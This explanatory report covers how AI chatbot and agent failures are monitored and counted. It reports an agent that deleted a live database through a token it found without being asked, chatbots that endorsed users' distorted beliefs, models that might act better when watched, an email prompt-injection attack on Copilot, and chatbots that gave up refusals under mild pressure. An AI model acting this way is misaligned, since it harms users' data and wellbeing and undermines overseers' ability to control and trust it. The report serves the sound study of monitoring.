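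That is good evidence that more capable models grade better, at least among one company's models. But Sheahan deliberately put more failures into the test set than occur in real use, so the result doesn't measure what share of flags would be correct in ordinary traffic. When failures are rare, most flags from even an excellent grader are false alarms.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Take a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a grader that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean conversations. In a million conversations, the results would look like this:

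| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean conversations | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The grader raises about 11 false alarms for each real case it catches. A developer who published the uncorrected flag rate would report 0.109%, nearly 11 times the true rate of 0.01%.

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways a flag can arise:

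flag rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean conversations that it flags. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.10899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, which matches the true rate. The same equation shows that this grader overstates the rate of any failure rarer than about one in 100 and understates the rate of any that is more common, because above that point the missed cases outnumber the false alarms.

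The correction is exact if the developer knows both error rates exactly, but no developer does. If the developer believed that the false-alarm rate was 0.11% when it was really 0.1%, the corrected failure rate would be below zero. Sampling can easily produce a larger error than that. Someone who hand-labelled 10,000 clean conversations would expect the grader to have flagged 10 of them, but could easily find 5 or 16 by chance, and so estimate the false-alarm rate at anywhere from 0.05% to 0.16%. The correction also becomes unstable when the grader flags failures only slightly more often than clean conversations, because the denominator is then small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

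For rare failures, it is usually better to have people review the flagged cases. Reviewing all 1,090 would identify the 90 real failures, and dividing 90 by the 90% catch rate gives an estimated 100 failures in total. The developer no longer needs the false-alarm rate, but still needs to measure the catch rate using many known failures, including ones the grader missed.

Developers can collect or invent such failures, but the grader may catch them more easily than the ones in real traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a correction based on error rates from a convenient test set can itself be misleading. Tamkin and colleagues found uneven errors when they compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings. The classifiers flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. They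 also often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation, so a catch rate measured on English stories would be wrong for translations.

A grader that misses most failures can be more dangerous than one that raises too many alarms, because its reports look reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model grading agents that handled customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one part of the data, it flagged nothing. No formula can recover the true failure rate from zero flags, because the corrected figure is zero or less whatever the catch rate. A retailer whose monitoring dashboard shows no wrong refunds should test the monitoring on a few known ones before relying on that result.

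Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.048% of conversations showed a user actually adopting a distorted belief, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample was very large, but it accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled, not for grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one clean conversation in 10,000, that would add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, more than the whole width of the interval.

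### What practitioners find hard

Few organisations have a developer's logs or research staff, and many struggle with more basic problems. The broadest survey of these problems is a report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. For the report, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, two small ones for federal and outside experts and a large one for its AI consortium. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, although the attendance figures it lists add up to 216. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted participants' comments and excerpts from the papers by theme.

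Several of the barriers affect the steps above. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and high-quality sets of correct answers to grade against. One said "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Logs may be scattered across several companies' systems, so nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. Metrics that suit one product often don't suit the next, which makes shared tools hard to build. People tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A model might also behave better under monitoring, just as it might in a test.

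Rao and colleagues also report complaints about the cost of human reviewers, a shortage of qualified staff, and customers who won't pay extra for monitoring. They list companies' secrecy and the rapid turnover of models as further barriers.

The report catalogues what practitioners and researchers say is difficult. It doesn't measure how common each barrier is or how much harm results, and the organisers chose whom to invite to the small workshops. Still, workshop participants talked relatively more about how people interact with AI systems, while the papers focused relatively more on security, so researchers may be neglecting problems with human interaction that practitioners meet every day.

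Participants also wanted agreed thresholds for when a decline in performance should trigger a review. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to set such thresholds for medical AI. It cites a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and says that clinicians mostly check performance by hand and sporadically.

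Their method turns monitoring into a sequence of statistical tests. The first asks whether the data have changed since release, for instance because the hospital now sees older patients or bought a new scanner. If so, a second test asks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin, τ, which the hospital sets in advance on clinical grounds:

- null hypothesis: performance before − performance now ≤ τ
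- alternative: performance before − performance now > τ

If the data are unlikely enough under the null hypothesis, the hospital concludes that the model has deteriorated too far. It then looks for the patient groups most affected, since performance can decline sharply for some groups even when the average is stable.

Suppose a model read 92% of 2,000 scans correctly before release, and the hospital will tolerate a drop of three percentage points. A year later, the model reads 87% of 400 newly checked scans correctly. The observed drop is five points, but a true drop of three would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not flag the drop as exceeding the hospital's limit. With 2,000 new scans and the same 87% accuracy, that probability would be about 2%, and the test would flag the drop.

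Fixing the margin and the error rate beforehand makes it much harder to explain away a bad result. The weakness is that the model is assumed to perform acceptably until someone shows that it has deteriorated. The correct diagnoses needed as labels are often late, expensive or missing, so a hospital that checks few scans will rarely raise an alarm. Dolin and colleagues treat the shortage of labels as an open problem and suggest choosing the most informative cases to check. A stricter regulator could reverse the hypotheses and make the hospital show that the drop in performance is *within* the margin. Too little checking would then count against the model.

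Dolin and colleagues deliberately exclude language models. Unlike most scans, a chatbot's reply to someone in distress may not have a right answer. Chatbot developers could still choose a margin in advance, but they would also have to include the grader's errors in the calculation.

### What the logs leave out

Much of the harm happens after the conversation ends. A user may send a message that Claude drafted, regret it and never tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues could identify such cases only when people came back and said so, as some did ("it wasn't me"). They regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. In the refund case, the log may contain only a polite conversation and a completed payment, while only the bank or the customer knows that the money went to a stranger.

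These studies also leave out large parts of the traffic. Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers from their published results, including everyone who builds products on Claude through its programming interface. Anthropic runs Clio on some of that traffic for safety investigations, but not for customers whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. Sheahan used only conversations whose users' settings let OpenAI use them to improve its models. A rate measured in consumer chats may therefore be a poor guide to the retailer's agent, which works inside a business and can move money.

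Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) explains that a cloud company that hosts such a model may hold the logs, but no central record exists when people run the model on their own hardware. The original developer may never learn how the model fails. One participant in the NIST workshops said these models are "impossible to retract."

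Grouping conversations by similarity can also help developers find failures that nobody thought to grade, because an analyst can notice a strange group without having looked for it. Anthropic used its Clio tool this way when it first let Claude operate a computer in October 2024. But a group needs many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and can never prove a behaviour absent. If an agent wiped a company's database once in ten million tasks, those cases would probably not form a group.

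### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can examine a developer's definitions and arithmetic, and sometimes its grader. Sharma and colleagues, for example, published their grading prompts, so anyone can run them on other conversations and see whether the labels look sensible. But outsiders generally can't draw their own sample of the real traffic, relabel it and recalculate the rate.

Public conversations can partly substitute for a developer's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, and had recent OpenAI models write new final replies. (OpenAI also replays its private traffic through unreleased models.) For three recent models, the resulting failure rates were on average within roughly a factor of three of those in real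 ChatGPT use, which is close enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. For the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors in the estimated rates were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Outsiders know how accurate the method is only because OpenAI checked it against private data.

Developers can also give outside researchers access to usage data. *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this for a Stanford team, which found "friction" in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations. That is hundreds of times the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues report, but the two figures hardly conflict, because friction includes users who explained too little and models that couldn't do a task, as well as models that made things up. Such access is valuable, though the company decides who gets it and on what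 terms.

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should collect usage data and link it to incident reports. The data would include the number of users, the volume of use by industry, the purposes people use a system for, and the extent to which it can use tools. Suppose a regulator has 30 reports of payments misdirected by retailers' agents and 10 by banks' agents. If usage data showed that the retailers' agents had made 100 times as many payments, the reported rate would be over 30 times higher for the banks' agents, and the regulator would know to investigate those first.

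Governments already do similar monitoring in other fields. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and has legal powers to demand data from businesses. The FDA monitors the effects of drugs across the population and can add warnings or withdraw a product. Stein and colleagues caution that such systems can have limited effects. Accident investigation, for example, sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries. They also acknowledge that usage figures can reveal a company's commercial plans, that conversations are private, that monitoring needs funding, and that details of misuse could help others copy it. If reporting is voluntary, the companies that cooperate may not be typical.

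Aggregated figures would address much of the privacy objection, because the government would never see a conversation. But the government would have to rely on the developer's grader for any failure rate the developer reported. To check that rate, an independent reviewer would have to label a random sample of conversations inside the developer's systems, including some in which the grader had found no failure.

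## Which failures of chatbots and agents are best documented?

Few failure modes have good evidence showing that they happen, how often they happen, and that they harm people. Courts have dealt with AI-invented citations in more than 2,000 cases, but nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain them. OpenAI has estimated how many people each week show signs of suicidal planning while using ChatGPT, but not ChatGPT's effect on them.

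### Invented court citations

A language model can write a convincing reference to a court decision that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six such decisions. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

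The French lawyer Damien Charlotin lists such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 129 in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. The most recent count, from the software vendor Vaquill, is 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database grew by about five cases a day between May and October 2026, though some of that growth may come from judges looking harder and from Charlotin finding older decisions.

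The individual entries are strong evidence that someone relied on invented material. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found, or at least implied, that this happened. An accusation from the opposing party is not enough. The evidence is weaker on which product was at fault, and some entries list the tool only as "unidentified" or "implied". In one Australian appeal, the court established that the cited authorities were fictitious but said only that the appellant had "perhaps" used a program such as ChatGPT.

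The database can't show how often the failure occurs. Charlotin points out that there are more fake citations than the ones he tracks, and nobody counts the filings that lawyers prepare with AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found false or invented material in 17 to 33% of the answers from specialised legal research tools. Those tools are now old, and the figure doesn't measure errors in filings, because a careful lawyer checks an answer before using it. Courts want to make that check compulsory, and UNC Law Library describes a change to one US state's rules that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings exist.

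Invented citations do real but often modest harm. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins warns that they waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on fake opinions. Charlotin told AFP that some of the lawyers involved still win because they were right on the merits.

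### Wrong answers about voting

Researchers have measured how often chatbots give wrong answers about voting rules, at least under test conditions. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's two AI search features. The researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them word for word. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

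Error rates varied widely around the 14% average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. A regulator considering a restriction on one product would need that product's own rate, because the average could be badly wrong for any of them.

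The researchers also asked the voting questions in Spanish, and 32% produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A test that graded only completed answers would not measure this difference.

McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and some of the companies objected. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its programming interface instead of the website. That concern is reasonable, since companies often add instructions to the consumer version of a chatbot, but the nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the interface and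 the website and found them similar. Microsoft did not dispute the figures and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

OpenAI objected instead to an experiment in which NPR pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. In most cases, NPR only had to say that the user was "in a hurry". OpenAI called this unrepresentative of how voters use ChatGPT. That may well be true, but the objection does not apply to the logistics questions, which came from real searches.

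Other tests have found quite different rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), six chatbots wrote guides for addresses in every US county, and 48% of the time they failed to say which congressional district the address was in. One guide included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. These results don't contradict the 14%, because counting incomplete answers as failures raises the rate, and a full voter guide gives a chatbot many more chances to make a mistake than a single question does. The rate also depends on the places tested. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) picked ten states for its test partly because their election rules had recently changed or were being disputed in court, which is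 where outdated answers are most likely.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. The share was therefore about ten times as high when there was least time to correct a wrong answer.

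Multiplying 0.51% by Claude's error rate of one in three would be a mistake, because most of those conversations may have been about candidates or news rather than deadlines, and people may phrase questions to a chatbot differently from a Google search. The tests show that wrong answers are common enough to be a hazard, but none of them followed real voters or identified anyone who lost a vote.

### Users in distress

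Evidence about distressed users comes mainly from developers' own monitoring. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million around that time, so these shares can be roughly converted into numbers of people.

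| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of messages is defined more broadly than the share of users, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement could shift the estimates considerably, and that its detection system produces false positives.

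These estimates show how many people might be harmed by a bad reply, but not how many received one. OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI does give absolute scores for a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, where automated graders rated 77% of the older model's replies as acceptable and 91% of the newer one's. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

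Even full access to the conversations would leave some uncertainty about the failure rate. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300 (0.33%). This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning, because the definitions differ and Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted people. The unit of counting matters even within OpenAI's data, where signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per weekly user as per message.

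Sharma and colleagues also looked for consequences, so their study comes closer to showing harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had apparently acted against their own values on Claude's advice, typically by sending messages it had drafted. Other users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some of them ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the researchers' summaries mention financial losses and legal trouble.

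Neither company's figures establish that the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning is consistent with ChatGPT having prevented many suicides, contributed to some or had no effect, because people may turn to it when they are already in a crisis. Anthropic's evidence is stronger, because the transcripts show Claude confirming a belief and the user then acting on it. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell what the user believed beforehand. Most users whose beliefs Claude distorted had sought its agreement, and some might have found that agreement elsewhere.

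The same difficulty affects the study's data on change over time. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They found that problems became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the increase continued over several months instead of happening all at once. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because problems also became more common within those subjects. The mix of users who rate conversations may also have changed. If models made fewer simple mistakes, for example, fewer users would have a reason to complain about them, and emotional conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

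To establish causation, researchers would need to compare similar people who received different treatment. A developer about to release a new model could give it to a random half of its users first and then, some weeks later, ask volunteers from both halves how they were doing. This could show whether one model is worse for people than another, but not how people would fare without chatbots.

### Agents that delete data

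Agents can cause serious damage without any attacker, as in the reported database deletion on Replit in July 2025. For a similar deletion in April 2026, both the customer and the hosting company published accounts, so outsiders can compare the two. (These cases differ from the intrusions that TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes, such as the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened during testing.)

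The customer was PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When the agent ran into login details that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for the whole account. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

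The volume also held its own backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane was writing about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, so both accounts are probably honest. PocketOS was disrupted, but it seems to have permanently lost much less than Crane feared. The OECD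 monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), however, lists "significant data loss" and attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting its task, without mentioning the token or the missing safeguards.

Those omissions matter because several things had to go wrong together. The agent took a drastic step nobody had asked for, using a credential nobody had given it for the task. It could do so only because a token with access to everything was in a file it could read. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Each of the narrower tokens he lists works in only one workspace, project or environment, but apparently does not limit what its holder can do there. If the domains belonged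 to the live system, a token for that system alone might still have allowed the agent to delete its data.

The deletion should also have been reversible. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately. Eleven days before this incident, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, described deleting the wrong volume with the same command. The post did not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee confirmed that the command bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the safeguard would now apply to the API too.

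This fix protects customers from their own mistakes as well as any agent's, so it is more useful at Railway than banning one model would be. It does not prevent the same agent behaviour at other hosting companies. An unconfirmed report on the same forum suggests that the behaviour is not limited to Cursor or Claude. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and said the agent then deleted the database and the disk that held its data. This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway's agent submits every destructive step to the user for review.

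We can't calculate how often agents do this, because nobody has published the number of tasks in which they could delete live data.

### Which records would explain a case

PocketOS is better documented than most agent failures, yet outsiders still can't say exactly why the agent acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues offer a way of finding out what is missing. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three types. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, including the task, the tools available and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes that result, in observing something, understanding it, choosing what to do or carrying it out. (The term is only a label for faulty behaviour, and does not assume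 that agents think as people do.)

In the PocketOS case, the unrestricted token and the lack of an undo were contextual factors. The agent made an error of understanding if it assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, and it made an error of decision when it deleted the volume without asking. The table shows what each type of record could add.

| Record | What it could show | What is public |
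|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent had read about the volume, and its reasoning before it acted | The command, and an explanation the agent wrote afterwards |
| System documentation | The agent's full instructions, and any filter that should have stopped the command | The names of the tool and model, and a few quoted rules |
| Tool information | What the token allowed, how deletion worked and where the backups were | Detailed accounts from Crane and Railway |

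The biggest gap is the agent's reasoning before the deletion. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. Ezell and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes before acting does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and an explanation written afterwards deserves even less trust. Crane nevertheless treats the agent's later explanation as a confession, because in it the agent lists the rules it broke and says that it "guessed" instead of checking.

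The rule that the agent quotes in its explanation forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which is separate from Git. The agent's earlier reasoning could show whether it treated the rule as applying in spirit and went ahead anyway, or never considered the rule at all. A broader rule might help in the second case, but in the first, probably only a technical block would.

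The same records are missing for EchoLeak, the researchers' email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model failed to recognise the hidden commands or recognised them and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but without the logs and details of the fix, outsiders can't judge how well it would stop a slightly different email.

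Sometimes the logs no longer exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved business customers opt out of storage. An investigator who heard about a failure two months later might find nothing. There are good privacy reasons for deleting logs, so the researchers suggest keeping them longer only where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. They would also let companies publish redacted logs.

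### Why some failures are counted and others aren't

Invented citations are well counted because they are unusually easy to catch in court. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check, a cited case either exists or doesn't, the judge can demand an explanation, and the ruling is often public. If a chatbot invents a law while telling a tenant that her landlord may keep her deposit, the error will probably go uncounted, because she may accept the answer and nobody else is likely to read it.

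Other failures fall in between. A company that loses its database will notice quickly but may prefer not to disclose it. Chatbots' answers about voting rules can be checked against official ones, but nobody does this routinely, so researchers had to ask the questions themselves. Bad replies to people in distress are the hardest to count because the conversations are private, experts disagree about what a good reply is, and the user may be in no state to judge.

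A long list of confirmed cases is therefore a poor guide to which failures are most common. The court database grew by about five cases a day in the middle of 2026. Sharma and colleagues estimate that Claude distorts users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 such conversations daily. The grader's mistakes could make that number much too high, but nearly all of the 48,000 would have to be mistakes for the true number to be as low as five.

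| Failure | Best evidence | Exposure | Does it happen? | How often? | Does it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court citations | Charlotin's 2,184 cases | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes, mostly wasted time and money |
| Wrong voting information | Innovating for the Public Good's test of seven products | 0.51% of US Claude.ai conversations in one week, over 5% on Election Day | Yes | 13.9% of test answers; unknown in real use | Plausible, not shown |
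| Bad replies to suicidal users | OpenAI's estimates and tests | 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users | Yes, in tests | No rate published for real use | Plausible, causation not shown |
| Distorted beliefs | Sharma and colleagues' graded conversations | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Yes | About 0.048%, subject to grading errors | Users describe harm, causation not shown |
| Agents deleting live data | Accounts by Crane and Abdelwahab | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes |

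## How long must a system be used before a rare failure appears?

Outsiders can't work out how often agents delete live data, but a company that has counted its own agent's tasks can calculate how high the rate could be, even if it has never seen a deletion. The same calculation shows why a failure that occurs once in a million uses could appear within an hour in a popular chatbot but take decades at a hospital.

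### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer's agent has paid 320,000 refunds and has never paid the same one twice. Let p be the true rate of double payment. Each refund then has a chance of 1 − p of avoiding the error, and if the refunds are independent of each other, the chance that n in a row avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

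(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 320,000 refunds, the bound is one in about 107,000. If the true rate were higher than that, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. (It doesn't follow that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower, because that also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe beforehand.)

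Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) set it out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can't rule out a true rate of one in 20.

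If some failures have occurred, we calculate the bound from the chance of seeing that many or fewer. For rare failures, this chance depends only on the expected number of failures, μ = n × p.

| Failures seen | Equation for the bound | μ | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e^(−μ) = 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05 | 4.7 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05 | 6.3 | 6.3/n |

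A product with no known failures can therefore have a higher upper bound on its failure rate than one with several. An agent that has handled 3,000 refunds without a failure could still fail as often as once in 1,000, while one that has failed twice in 100,000 refunds probably fails less than once in 15,000. A regulator who restricted only the second agent might well have restricted the more reliable one.

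The bound is a poor forecast, though. If 3/n were its actual failure rate, a new agent with 3,000 clean refunds would be expected to fail 1,000 times in its next million, but there is no reason to think the actual rate is 3/n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Say ten programs each handle one step of a refund, and 3,000 refunds have passed through all ten without an error. Adding ten bounds of one in 1,000 gives one in 100 for the whole process, but the same 3,000 refunds show directly that the bound is one in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means stating what one already knew about the likely rate and considering the full range of uncertainty when making the decision. That is sound advice for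 a retailer assessing its own risk, but a regulator should be more careful with it, because the prior knowledge usually comes from the developer, who wants to sell the product.

### How long the wait is

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million uses without a failure. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day reaches that number in 43 minutes. A hospital agent that staff use 200 times a day takes about 41 years.

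These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If the detection probability is d, each use has a probability of only p × d of producing a recorded failure, so the requirement becomes:

clean uses needed ≈ 3/(p × d)

| System | Uses per day | Wait if every failure is noticed | Wait if one in 1,000 is noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot | 100 million | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Retailer's refund agent | about 3,600 | 2.3 years | 2,300 years |
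| Hospital agent | 200 | 41 years | 41,000 years |

The chatbot already gets plenty of use, and its wait is 30 days rather than 43 minutes only because its developer detects so few failures. If the developer noticed one failure in ten instead of one in 1,000, the wait would fall to about seven hours. The hospital would wait 41 years even with perfect detection, because it doesn't use the agent enough. If it pooled its records with those of similar hospitals, a hundred of them would together need 150 days, provided they used the same model in much the same way and told each other about failures.

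Detection also determines how many people a failure affects before anyone records it. At a rate of one in a million, the chatbot fails 100 times a day, or about 3,000 times in the 30 days. That number doesn't depend on how rare the failure is, because multiplying the uses needed, 3/(p × d), by the failure rate p leaves 3/d, which is 3,000 whenever d is one in 1,000. A rarer failure takes longer to reach 3,000 cases, but the developer is no more likely to hear about it before then.

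One report may not be enough to convince a developer that there is a pattern. If the developer acts only after three similar reports, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, as in the table of bounds, and the chatbot's wait grows from 30 days to 63. If nobody would notice the failure, d is zero, and no amount of use without a reported failure is evidence that the failure is rare.

### When the formula fails

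The formula assumes that each use is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, which is often untrue. Suppose the refund agent misdirects one refund in ten whenever the account lookup is down, and the lookup is down on one day in 200. On average, one refund in 2,000 goes wrong. But a 90-day quarter has a 64% chance of containing no outage. After 320,000 correct refunds in such a quarter, the retailer would calculate that at most one refund in 107,000 goes wrong, when the true rate is more than 50 times higher. The independent trials here are days, and 90 days without a failure show only that the lookup is down on fewer than about one day in 30.

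The users may also change. Three million chatbot conversations collected in 43 minutes all come from the same time of day, and mostly from countries where people are awake, so they provide little evidence about exam season or an election. Even a whole quarter's record may include few cases from some kinds of customer. If 2% of the retailer's refunds are in foreign currencies, the 320,000 clean refunds include only 6,400 of those, and the bound for them is about one in 2,100. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's reliability is always specific to an environment. They note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict it for one environment from tests in another.

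Attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never try. Microsoft 365 Copilot had presumably processed a great many harmless emails before researchers wrote one that could make it leak data. Once such a method is public, the failure rate depends mainly on how many people use the method, and the system's earlier clean record is almost irrelevant.

Other harms appear only after prolonged use. Even 100 million conversations on a chatbot's first day can't show how three months of daily use affects a person's friendships. To show that fewer than one regular user in 1,000 suffers a particular harm within three months, the developer would have to follow 3,000 regular users for that long and find no case. Following more users could rule out lower rates of harm, but it would still take three months.

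The count may have to start again when the supplier replaces the model. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is due to be available for about 14 months. A hospital that used an agent built on it 200 times a day would collect about 85,000 uses in that time. Even if all of them passed without a failure, the lowest upper bound the hospital could put on the failure rate would be about one in 28,000, and it would reach that bound only as the model was retired.

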